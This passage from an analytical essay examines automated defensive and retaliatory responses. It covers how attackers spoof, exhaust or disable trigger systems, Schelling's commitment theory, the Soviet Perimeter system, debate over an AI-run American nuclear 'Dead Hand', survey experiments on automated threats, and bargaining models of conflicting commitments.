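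The defender may not know which kind of threat he faces. In the example, the even-damage plan results in damage of 45 whatever happens, while the concentrated plan results in 40 against chance and 60 against an attacker. The even-damage plan is therefore better on average once the chance of a strategic attacker exceeds one in four. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, reach a similar result with data on 47 American urban areas. They find that planning for a strategic attacker is generally preferable even when the attacker is much more likely to be non-strategic. However, they assume that attacker and defender value the targets alike. This makes the game-theoretic plan look better than it is, because a defender who misjudges what the attacker wants will protect the wrong places.

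Historical success rates can make this mistake harder to notice. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who has records of two types of attack but doesn't know that some of the attackers were elite and others ordinary.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

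The defender sees only the bottom row and automates his response to attack A. But B is the easier attack for both groups, and A has the better record only because the elite usually chose it. If the new defence pushes attackers from A to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The 46% accurately summarised past attacks, but it depended on the attackers' choices, which the defence changed.

An attacker can also stay with the same target and try harder. In the model of Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, he chooses how much effort to spend after seeing the defence. One of their examples sets the probability of damage at

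*P* = *a* / (10(*a* + *d* + *c*))

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the defender's spending and *c* is the security the target has anyway. Suppose *c* is 1, success is worth 500 to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs him 1. With no defence, his best effort is about 6.1, and the probability of damage is 8.6%. If the defender spends 11.5, the attacker's best effort rises to 12.5, and the probability falls to 5%. It would have fallen to 3.3% if he had kept his effort the same, so his reaction cancels about a third of the benefit. Beyond that point further defence reduces his effort, and at 49 he gives up.

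This happens only at targets he values highly. If success were worth less than 40 to him, his effort would fall from the start, and if it were worth less than 10, he would never attack. An automatic defence may therefore work well at minor sites but attract a more determined attack at the most important one.

### Spoofing the trigger

Many computer systems lock an account after a set number of wrong passwords. The lock is meant to stop intruders, but wrong guesses from anyone will trigger it, so an opponent who knows an account's name can lock out its owner. In 2017 a malicious program called QakBot locked large numbers of employees out of their companies' networks. The lockouts seem to have been a by-product of its attempts to guess passwords and spread, but someone could cause them deliberately to stop a company working.

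Spoofing changes the comparison between acting at once and having a person check first. The earlier condition for automating was *p*·*d*·*L* > (1 − *p*)·*f*·*C*. Suppose an opponent sends fake signals to the detector in that worked example until only one trigger in twenty is genuine, and a wrongful response costs 100 instead of 10 because it now shuts out customers or hits a bystander. The other numbers stay the same.

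| | Before spoofing | After spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a trigger is genuine (*p*) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Cost of a wrongful response (*C*) | 10 | 100 |
| Gain from acting at once | 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 |
| Cost of acting at once | 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 | 0.95 × 0.8 × 100 = 76 |

The verdict reverses by a wide margin. Either change would be enough by itself, though the higher cost of error only just.

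To bring *p* down this far, the opponent needs about 110 fake signals for every six genuine ones. That would be hard if each fake required moving a tank division, but a computer can send 110 wrong passwords in moments. A designer should therefore ask how easily an outsider can produce the trigger, a question that doesn't arise for a seismograph on a remote coast.

The opponent also needs to spoof the system only once, on the day when the response would most harm the system's owner. If the system had a clean record for years before that, its average *p* over the whole period would still look excellent.

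### Wearing the defender out

Restoring the human check protects against wrongful responses, but it lets the opponent exploit the checkers' limited time and attention. In the example, six of the 120 triggers are now genuine. If each check takes ten minutes, one person needs 20 hours to check them all. Tired checkers make more mistakes, and those who have just dismissed a hundred alarms are likely to dismiss the next. The formula treats the quality of the check as fixed, but an opponent can lower it by setting off false alarms.

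The owner of an automatic system may tire of false alarms and raise the threshold or turn the system off. In the spring of 1973 Israel called up some of its reserves, at considerable expense, after warnings of an Egyptian attack that did not come. In October Egyptian troops massed at the Suez Canal again, under cover of an exercise. Israeli intelligence judged war unlikely, and the government ordered a general mobilisation only on the morning of the attack. Historians disagree about whether Egypt was bluffing in the spring or had postponed a real attack. Either way, the expensive false alarm made another call-up harder for Israel to justify.

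Bad weather also causes false alarms, but only an opponent can watch for the moment when the defender loses patience and loosens the rule, and attack then.

### Disabling the sensor

On 7 October 2023 Hamas drones dropped explosives on cameras, communications equipment and remotely operated guns along the fence around Gaza, as gunmen moved to cross it. The guns needed operators, who relied on the cameras, so destroying a few exposed devices weakened the whole system.

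A designer must decide in advance how the system will treat a silent sensor. An attacker who destroys the sensor will meet no response if the system treats silence as normal, and will set off a false alarm if it treats silence as a sign of attack. The missile unit with orders to fire when it loses contact with headquarters has the second weakness.

Sometimes the opponent only has to wait for a failure. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only on days when his chance of success exceeds some threshold. The more patient he is, the higher he can set that threshold, so the success rate of attacks depends on his patience as well as on the defence. If a camera is out of order one day in twenty, about one storm in twenty will arrive on such a day, but a thief who can tell when the camera isn't working will come only on those days.

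### Setting two others against each other

In 1954 Israeli military intelligence had agents plant firebombs at American and British-linked sites in Egypt. It hoped that local groups would be blamed and that Britain would keep its troops at the Suez Canal. Egyptian police caught the agents, and the plan failed. London and Washington had time to learn who was responsible, which they would not have had if an automatic response had triggered an immediate reprisal.

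An outsider can also exploit someone else's bad reputation to avoid blame. Baliga and colleagues cite American officials who said that Russian military intelligence attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, using North Korean internet addresses. The attackers seem to have wanted to hide their role rather than start a fight, but a system that retaliated automatically against the apparent source would have hit North Korea.

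The model in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* has several potential attackers and one defender, who sees only an imperfect signal of who attacked, if anyone did. The defender can perceive an attack that didn't happen, miss one that did, or blame the wrong party. If one attacker becomes more active, the defender suspects him more after every signal and the others less. The others then run less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too. In the model, the attackers most worth imitating are aggressive ones whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender is readiest to believe they are guilty.

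Experts suspected the Chinese government of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American computer systems, but Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that Chinese civilians or another state could have been responsible. Suspicion of China gives outsiders a reason to route attacks through Chinese computers. Because they might do so, China can deny attacks that are its own.

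It might seem to follow that a readier response is always worse when attackers can hide. The model gives a more precise answer. Let an attacker gain *g* from an attack and lose 1 if the defender retaliates against him, and let *R*(*s*) be the chance of retaliation after signal *s*. He attacks if

*g* > Σ [P(*s* | he attacks) − P(*s* | nobody attacks)] × *R*(*s*)

The extra risk of retaliation from attacking is what deters an opponent. Retaliating after a signal that is equally likely whether or not he attacks adds nothing to that extra risk.

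One of the examples has a single attacker and two signals that might justify retaliation. The clear signal follows half of all attacks and appears in a sixth of quiet periods. The ambiguous signal appears a third of the time whether or not there is an attack. If the defender decides only after seeing the signal, she retaliates half the time after each, so attacking raises the probability of retaliation by (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 = 1/6. If she can commit in advance, her best policy is to retaliate three times in four after the clear signal and never after the ambiguous one. Attacking then raises the probability of retaliation by 1/4.

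Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best advance commitment never makes any attacker more likely to attack. This supports standing responses, but only those with a well-chosen trigger. If a third party learns to produce the clear signal in half of all quiet periods, the difference in the formula falls to zero, and the suspect faces the same risk of retaliation whether or not he attacks. Spoofing therefore removes the deterrent as well as causing wrongful retaliation.

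*Cyber War* (Clarke and Knake, 2010) proposes holding governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. A 1998 incident illustrates the risk of applying such a rule automatically. While the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, intruders took data from American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the American government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not.

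Better detection can also backfire if it attributes the additional attacks to the wrong attacker. Suppose a defender retaliates only when she is at least 75% sure who is guilty. At first her sensor misses a third of A's attacks, but when it points to A, she is 76% sure that A is guilty. She then improves it so that it catches all of A's attacks, but the newly detected ones look like B's. When the sensor points to B, she is no longer 75% sure, so B attacks whenever he can. Because B now attacks so often, she can no longer be 75% sure when the sensor points to A either. She stops retaliating against both, and both attack at every opportunity.

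In the same model, adding a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it instead of a stronger one in doubtful cases. Adding a more destructive weapon always helps, but this result depends on nobody answering the retaliation, an assumption that matters for armed conflict.

### When the opponent wants the response

Some attackers want retaliation, although the argument so far assumes that it hurts them. In August 1968 the Basque separatist group ETA killed a police chief, Melitón Manzanas, and Franco's government responded with a state of emergency and mass arrests in the province. ETA's strategists had described a cycle of action and repression that they expected would win Basques to their side.

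Kydd and Walter (2006) treat such provocation as one of the main strategies of terrorism. The extremists want the government to respond with indiscriminate violence so that ordinary people who are unsure about the government will conclude that it is their enemy. A response confined to the attackers does much less to turn these people against the government, but it requires intelligence about who the attackers are, which takes time to gather.

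An automatic response can encourage an attack if the attacker benefits from retaliation. Suppose an extremist group loses 0.2 by mounting an attack and gains only if retaliation follows, which brings it recruits worth 0.5. The group attacks whenever the chance of retaliation is above 40%. A hostile state that gains 0.3 from an attack and loses 1 from retaliation attacks whenever that chance is below 30%. Certain retaliation therefore deters the state but gives the extremists a reason to attack. Only a chance between 30% and 40% deters both, and it would be hard to set a policy that precisely.

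In *Ecology of Terror Defense*, Keohane and Zeckhauser argue that threatening retaliation can no longer be the main way to contain enemies who are terrorists. This still leaves room for a standing response that protects people without punishing anyone, such as locking cockpit doors, because it gives a provocateur no outrage to exploit. A rule fixed in advance could even help if it limited what an angry government was allowed to do the day after an attack.

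Extremists can also provoke two governments into fighting each other. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models two players who are unsure of each other's intentions and an extremist who can send a public message, such as a violent act. A hawkish extremist can frighten both players into aggression if each wants to be aggressive when he expects aggression from the other. The extremist cannot do this in a game like Chicken, where a player who expects aggression prefers to yield.

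Standing responses may remove this protection. In a game of Chicken, a leader who believes the other side has become more aggressive can still back down. If a rule orders a strike after any apparent strike, he cannot, and an extremist who can imitate a strike can trigger a real one without persuading him of anything.

### Do secret or random thresholds help?

The defender could keep the details secret, so that an opponent doesn't know what threshold to stay below. Randomising can achieve something similar without keeping the rule secret. Suppose an opponent gains 1 for every unit of damage he does and loses 20 if the defender responds. If he knows that the threshold is 10, he stops just below it. If the defender instead draws a new threshold each time, anywhere from 5 to 15 with equal probability, each unit of damage above 5 raises the chance of a response by ten percentage points. The opponent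 would then lose 2 on average for each extra 1 he gains, so he stops at 5. This halves the damage, even though the average threshold is still 10.

A random threshold works because the response is severe. If the response did the opponent only 5 units of harm, each unit of attack above 5 would add 0.5 to his expected harm and still gain him 1. If his largest possible attack were 14, he would then stay just below a known threshold of 10 but go all the way to 14 against the random one. Randomising also makes the defender respond to some small incidents that may be innocent, which is a serious drawback when the response is lethal.

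Complete secrecy creates a different problem. An opponent who wrongly believes that the threshold is 15 may do 14 units of damage and suffer a response that would have deterred him had he known about it. Zhuang and Bier conclude that a defender should generally advertise her defences. They reason that she could always announce the defence she would have chosen in secret, so she can do at least as well by announcing, provided the attacker has a single best reply. But in their model a defence is an amount of protection, and knowing the amount does not show an attacker how to fake a trigger.

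Brown and Cox also see some value in openness, since an attacker who learns that his plans will fail may not attack. In their example, an attacker has two plans and can find out in advance whether each will work. There is a 28% chance that neither will, in which case he does not attack. But openness does not make the defender safer in this example. An attacker without this information chooses the better plan and succeeds 60% of the time, while the informed attacker succeeds 72% of the time because he uses only a plan that will work.

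A defender can announce the consequences of an attack while hiding how the sensor recognises one. Baliga and colleagues' results support this secrecy. They find that better information can sometimes weaken deterrence when attackers know about it, but that a defender who improves her information without their knowledge can only gain. Secrecy also makes the sensor harder to spoof, because attackers don't know what signal to imitate.

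An opponent may discover such secrets by testing the rule, because an automatic rule reacts in the same way to the same signal. If a fixed threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 16, he can locate it to within one unit in four trials by halving the range each time. Random thresholds are harder to find this way, and heavy penalties make each trial more harmful to him. A spoofer may escape those penalties, however, if the response falls on somebody else.

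## When does an automatic threat deter?

The best argument for using a standing response against an opponent is that a threat can make attacks rarer, and automating the threat may make it more believable. A flood barrier, by contrast, has no effect on how often storms occur.

### Why freedom to choose weakens a threat

Suppose a state threatens nuclear war if a rival seizes a small piece of territory. Once the rival has seized it, carrying out the threat would destroy both countries and recover nothing. The rival can foresee that the first state will then prefer to back down, so the threat may not prevent the seizure.

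The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threatener can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. The rival then no longer has to guess whether the threatener would choose to follow through, because the response is out of the threatener's hands.

In the earlier game of Chicken, where a collision costs each driver 10, the first driver to commit to holding wins. A gets 1 if he commits first, because B then yields, and −1 if B commits first and A has to yield. Committing first helps A because it removes his option to yield, which he would have wanted to use if B had held.

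The usual image of an automatic threat is a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that a machine comes closer to giving up control in this way than older methods do. A leader can make a public vow, put missiles on high alert or give launch authority to junior officers, but someone must still decide to fire. A computer launches when its conditions are met, however disastrous the result, unless it is programmed to weigh the consequences.

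Human threats may be more believable than this argument assumes. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) cites research on the psychology of revenge, which helps explain why leaders would retaliate even with nothing left to gain. If an attacker already expects an angry response to a nuclear strike, automation isn't needed to convince him. Automation should therefore add the most credibility when anger is a weaker motive, as with a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's territory.

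### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling also described a weaker kind of threat, which creates a risk of disaster instead of a certainty. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe him, since both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in before that happens.

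In the Chicken game, let *r* be the chance of a collision if B holds out, and suppose that A otherwise gives way. B expects (1 − *r*) − 10*r* from holding out and −1 from yielding. He yields if

*r* > 2/11, or about 18%

A 20% risk is therefore enough, and it is much easier for A to accept than a certain collision, because if B holds out, A expects −2.8 instead of −10. Running the 20% risk is better for A than giving in at the start if he thinks B is at least 47% likely to yield. Full commitment is better than giving in only if he puts that chance above 82%.

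The worse the disaster, the smaller the risk needed to deter. If B loses 1,000 in a collision instead of 10, he yields once the risk passes about 0.2%. This is why a small chance of nuclear war might influence a government that would dismiss a threat to start one deliberately.

Schelling imagined a "little black box" that might start a war on any given day until the opponent complied. As Johnson explains, Schelling thought that the more automatic such a device was, the less reason an opponent would have to prolong the crisis by testing the owner's nerve. Johnson adds that a government may lose less face by giving way to a danger outside anyone's control than to a rival.

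However, leaders tend to overestimate how well they can control events and how firmly their rivals control their own forces, so they may overlook the risk that is supposed to frighten them. Johnson concludes that the dangers outweigh any likely bargaining advantage, though he acknowledges that his argument, like Schelling's, is mostly deductive.

### Does the opponent know of the rule and believe it?

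A rule cannot deter an opponent who has never heard of it. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) say a state that automates its response but cannot prove it is like a driver who tears out his steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window.

A government can announce its rule, as North Korea did in a 2022 law, but the announcement does not prove that a working system exists. Satellite photographs can show tanks at a border but not what a program will do. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note that no state is likely to show its enemy the source code, since the enemy might find a weakness in it. If claiming to have an automatic system brings an advantage, governments will be tempted to claim one without building it.

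Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could make a claim to have an automatic system more believable by demonstrating the system or staking his reputation on a public statement. The opponent's spies might confirm that it exists. The claim is also more plausible from a ruler who is losing a war or doesn't trust his generals.

An automatic threat can deter an opponent who doubts that it is real. In the Chicken example, *r* can also stand for the chance that A's claim is true, so B yields if he thinks that chance is above 18%. Threats stop working if too many governments bluff. If nine in ten governments that claim to have automated their response are lying, and their opponents know it, any one claim has a 10% chance of being true. The opponents therefore hold out, and the one government in ten that told the truth ends up in a war.

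Safety features make an automatic threat less believable, because an opponent has reason to expect that the owner will use any override he has kept.

### Can the opponent comply, and is he safe if he does?

An opponent can comply only if he knows what the rule forbids and can control everyone whose actions might trigger it. A scenario that Schwartz and Horowitz wrote for a survey illustrates both problems, though they did not design it to. In it, Russia threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops in Estonia, but its automatic system is set to fire when it detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. If the trigger is read literally, an exercise in another country could set it off while every NATO member was respecting the threat. A single member that defied Russia could also bring retaliation on the rest.

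An opponent can usually comply more easily when the rule only requires him to refrain from something. If he has to withdraw troops or abandon a promise, everyone can see that he gave in. Schwartz and Horowitz give this as one reason for researchers' general finding that compelling an opponent to act is harder than deterring him from acting.

Complying must also make the opponent safer. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if he believes he won't be shot for standing still. An automatic system prone to false alarms weakens that assurance.

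Let *h* be the chance of disaster if B defies the threat, and *e* the chance of disaster by mistake if he complies. Defying is worth 1 − 11*h* to B, and complying is worth −1 − 9*e*, so he complies if

11*h* > 2 + 9*e*

If defiance leads to disaster half the time, B still complies as long as the chance of a mistake is below about 39%. If defiance leads to disaster only 20% of the time, that chance must be below about 2%. A threat that leaves a lot to chance must therefore rarely go off by mistake. But the faults that make the threat frightening may also set it off when the opponent has done nothing.

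### The Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known attempt to automate nuclear retaliation is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Horowitz and colleagues draw on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, who described roughly the following sequence:

1. In a crisis, someone switches the system on.
2. A network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors monitors Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
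3. If the sensors detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, launch authority passes to duty officers in an underground bunker. Estimates of the delay range from about 15 minutes to an hour.
5. The officers launch rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in their silos.

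The system required both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact, so a broken cable alone would not have set it off. Its last step also makes it a form of pre-authorisation.

The sources disagree about whether the Soviet Union put the system into service. Horowitz and colleagues cite two former insiders who said it had been studied or developed but never deployed, though these two may have meant only a fully automatic version. Two others said it was active, but were unclear about how much was automatic. Its present state is also uncertain. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, cite a former commander of Russia's missile forces who said it had been improved and was working. Johnson mentions media reports that it now uses artificial intelligence, but doesn't vouch for them.

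If the system existed, Soviet leaders did not tell the Americans about it, which makes little sense if they built it to deter an attack. According to the former officers, its purpose was to influence the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who receives an uncertain warning of an attack may feel he has to launch immediately, before enemy missiles destroy his forces or kill him. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real.

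The earlier condition for acting without a human check, *p*·*d*·*L* > (1 − *p*)·*f*·*C*, makes this argument more precise. Here *p* is the chance that the warning is genuine, *L* is the value the leader places on being able to retaliate, and *d* is the share of that value he would lose by waiting. *C* is the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and *f* is the chance that waiting would reveal a false alarm. Suppose the warning has a 10% chance of being genuine and waiting would reveal nine false alarms in ten. If *d* is 0.9, launching immediately makes sense only if *L* is more than nine times *C*. If Perimeter reduces *d* to 0.1, *L* must be more than 81 times *C*.

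This is a good argument for a delayed response that requires evidence of an actual explosion, and it works even if the enemy knows nothing about the system. It doesn't support a system that launches as soon as radar shows incoming missiles, because that would automate the mistake Perimeter was supposed to prevent. The argument also rests on what former officers said about Perimeter's purpose, and there is no direct evidence that Perimeter made any Soviet leader more patient.

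Secrecy also had a drawback. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a state may misjudge the risks its rival is willing to take, which makes accidental escalation more likely. An American planner who didn't know about Perimeter could have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, argued in August 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own. Their main concern was the shrinking time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. A president might then be unable to confirm the attack,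 choose a response and transmit the order before it destroyed the command system.

They considered three other solutions but thought each had serious drawbacks. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by moving missiles around on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place fast missiles near its rivals' borders, so that the shared danger would push them towards arms control.

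In their fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. This goes well beyond Perimeter because the system itself would assess the threat and choose the response. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the proposal as giving artificial intelligence control of the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative, writing that artificial intelligence was "no panacea" and that their main concern was that the country address the problem of shrinking decision time, whichever solution it chose.

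In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputed the claim that decision time was shrinking. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic weapon that glides to its target after a missile releases it, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but can't reach a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are a real danger to Washington, but O'Brien noted that this had been true for decades. In his view, Russia designed the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

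O'Brien's reply is convincing about Avangard and Poseidon, but it doesn't settle the matter because the six-minute figure was for hypersonic cruise missiles, which he did not discuss separately.

O'Brien's objection about the quality of the information was stronger. Lowther and McGiffin mentioned a program that had become the world's best player of the board game Go, although they acknowledged that nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repeated play. O'Brien pointed out that a Go program can always see where every piece is. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and might destroy the sensors and communication links, so the system could be least reliable when it was needed.

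O'Brien thought automation could help sort intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the crisis. Software that found such links sooner could have helped analysts warn American leaders, who were planning an invasion, and it would have needed no authority to launch weapons.

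The value of an automatic threat depends above all on whether the country could still retaliate after taking time to decide. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, backup communications, and sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if their government was destroyed. The letters are also a standing response, but the commanders would have time to confirm that the government had been destroyed. To deter an attack, retaliation has to be likely, but it doesn't have to be fast. The case for automation is therefore stronger for a state whose weapons might not survive a first strike than for one with missile submarines hidden at sea. Horowitz and colleagues likewise expect states to be more willing to accept the risks of automation when they are less sure they could retaliate.

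The United States, Britain, France and China have each made some commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a growing international consensus on the principle, but notes that there are no agreed definitions. Without them, even Perimeter might count as being under human control, because its final step depended on officers in a bunker.

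### Survey experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They asked British adults and members of parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that President Putin had then threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The threat was ordinary in one version, while in the other an artificial intelligence system would launch the weapon automatically. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

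| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 adults | About 1,060 adults | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear effect |
| Effect on support for crossing Putin's red line | Down | No clear effect | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on the perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear effect |

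In Study 1, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the ordinary one. Even so, between 42% and 47% in each group supported crossing it.

The story in Study 1 stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed this sentence for Study 2 because a real system might include an override. The automated threat still seemed more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that part of the effect depends on people believing nobody can stop the machine.

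The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, but were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that voters would forgive them more readily for backing down when faced with an unprecedented kind of threat. The study did not test either explanation, and with only 117 participants, chance could account for some of the pattern.

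The 2025 version of the paper also included a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs' opposition to crossing the red line shifted by 0.39 on a seven-point scale when the threat became explicitly nuclear, and by only another 0.18 when it was also automated. Whether Putin's threat was explicitly nuclear mattered more to them than whether it was automated. The 2026 journal version reports the same main findings and describes the results as "somewhat inconsistent" across the three studies. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the 9-to-13-point changes in attitude "meaningful but modest".

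The finding about accidents complicates the argument for automation. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by about the same amount whether or not NATO complied. In the formula for compliance above, *h* and *e* both rise, and these changes nearly cancel out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government might back down because it fears an accident. But this makes sense only if Russia would then switch the system off, and the threat included no such promise.

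Participants in the experiments also learned that the system existed and that their own intelligence services had confirmed it, which are two of the hardest conditions for deterrence to meet. A real government would have to work this out for itself, and Russia might be bluffing. The surveys therefore can't show whether a state could convince its opponent that it had automated its weapons.

The results also can't show what a government would do in a real crisis. An MP answering a questionnaire has no allies to consult and no classified intelligence, and can't respond by negotiating, sabotaging the system or making a counter-threat. The results measure the first reactions of people in one country to one imaginary crisis. The threat in that crisis would help an invader keep what he had taken, so if automation does make threats more effective, it does so for aggressors as well as defenders.

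## What happens when both sides have committed to act?

In the game of Chicken, a driver who commits to keep going straight wins if the other driver has not done the same, but if both commit, they crash. Each standing response then works as its owner intended, but together they produce the result both owners most wanted to avoid.

Economists have studied this problem mainly through bargaining, in which two sides must divide something and lose the benefit of a deal if they can't agree. They call this outcome impasse, disagreement or conflict. They use models to estimate how often the two sides will make incompatible commitments, and to explain why rational people would take that risk.

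Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, first applied his argument for giving up the freedom to retreat to bargainers. Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, quote his example of a union that wants a wage of $2 and expects the management to offer $1.60. The union's officials stir up the members so much that the officials would lose their positions if they accepted less than $2. That may force the management to pay $2. But if the managers have meanwhile promised their shareholders to pay no more than $1.60, there will be a strike, even though both sides might have preferred $1.80 to a strike.

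### Crawford's model of disagreement

The economist Vincent Crawford formally modeled part of Schelling's argument in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates the model with a small change. Two bargainers divide a pie worth 1, and they announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than 1, each bargainer privately learns the cost of backing down. With probability *q* this cost exceeds the value of the whole pie, and otherwise it is zero. Each then either sticks to the demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, both get nothing.

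A bargainer with the high cost always sticks to its demand. In one equilibrium, a bargainer with no cost always gives way, and each side demands (1 + *q*)/2. If *q* is 0.2, each demands 0.6, and neither gives way 4% of the time. Each gets 0.48 on average. The aggressive demand is worth the risk because a bargainer who asked only for the 0.4 left by the other would get 0.4 for certain.

If *q* is 0.8, each side demands 0.9 and conflict occurs 64% of the time. Each side expects only 0.18, but would otherwise have to settle for 0.1.

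Crawford found that conflict is unavoidable when the high cost is unlikely enough. In Dutta's version, every equilibrium has some risk of conflict if *q* is below one half. This is because a bargainer who abandons a peaceful division to demand more wins if only she is stuck (probability *q*(1 − *q*)) and loses everything if both are stuck (probability *q*²). When *q* is below one half, she is more likely to win than to lose everything.

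### Why both sides still commit

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, leave it to chance whether a commitment holds. Their model works as follows:

1. Two bargainers must divide a pie worth 1, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.
2. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to stay flexible or to pay a small cost *c* and try to commit to a share.
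3. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other. A bargainer whose attempt fails is flexible again.
4. If only one is committed, the other accepts whatever is left. If both are committed to shares that add up to more than 1, there is no deal.

They find that when *q* is below 1, repeatedly ruling out choices that are worse than an alternative whatever the other side does leaves only one outcome. In that outcome, both bargainers try to commit to the whole pie, and conflict occurs with probability *q*².

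Suppose *q* is 0.8, and that the two split the pie evenly if both attempts fail.

| Which attempts succeed | Probability | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| Only A's | 16% | 1 | 0 |
| Only B's | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 4% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each side expects 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18, minus a small deduction for trying to commit. If neither had tried, each would have had 0.5.

Both sides can predict this, but neither can avoid it by being the only one to hold back. The next table gives their expected shares before subtracting the cost *c*, with A's share first.

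| | B stays flexible | B tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| **A tries to commit** | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.18, 0.18 |

As long as *c* is below 0.08, A and B each do better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither tried. This changes the game from Chicken, in which each side wants to yield if the other will hold, to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

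A has reason to commit because B has claimed everything. If B's attempt succeeds, A gets nothing whether or not she has committed, but if it fails, her own commitment can win her the whole pie. She risks only the cost of trying. Miettinen and Perea explain that even a small chance of the other side's commitment failing makes it worth betting on being the only one to succeed.

The two cannot protect themselves by each committing to half, because committing means giving up a small amount, *c*. If B commits to half, A gets half without committing, so she has no reason to give up *c*. But if A stays flexible, B does better to claim everything.

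Commitments can fail when an event gives the bargainer an excuse to retreat. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, give an example from climate talks. A government insists that each country cut emissions in proportion to its emissions per person. New evidence then shows that its own emissions are much higher than expected, so its negotiators can drop the demand. For a standing military response, *q* would be the chance that the response is still in force when it is triggered, with no override, breakdown or disobedient officer to stop it.

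Each side has a reason to make its own response more reliable, even though both lose when both do so. Suppose each side's attempt to commit succeeds half the time. The chance of conflict is then 25%, and each side's expected share is 0.375. If A raises her reliability to 0.8, her expected share rises to 0.45 and B's falls to 0.15. B can raise that to 0.18 by matching her, but A's share then also falls to 0.18, and the chance of conflict rises to 64%.

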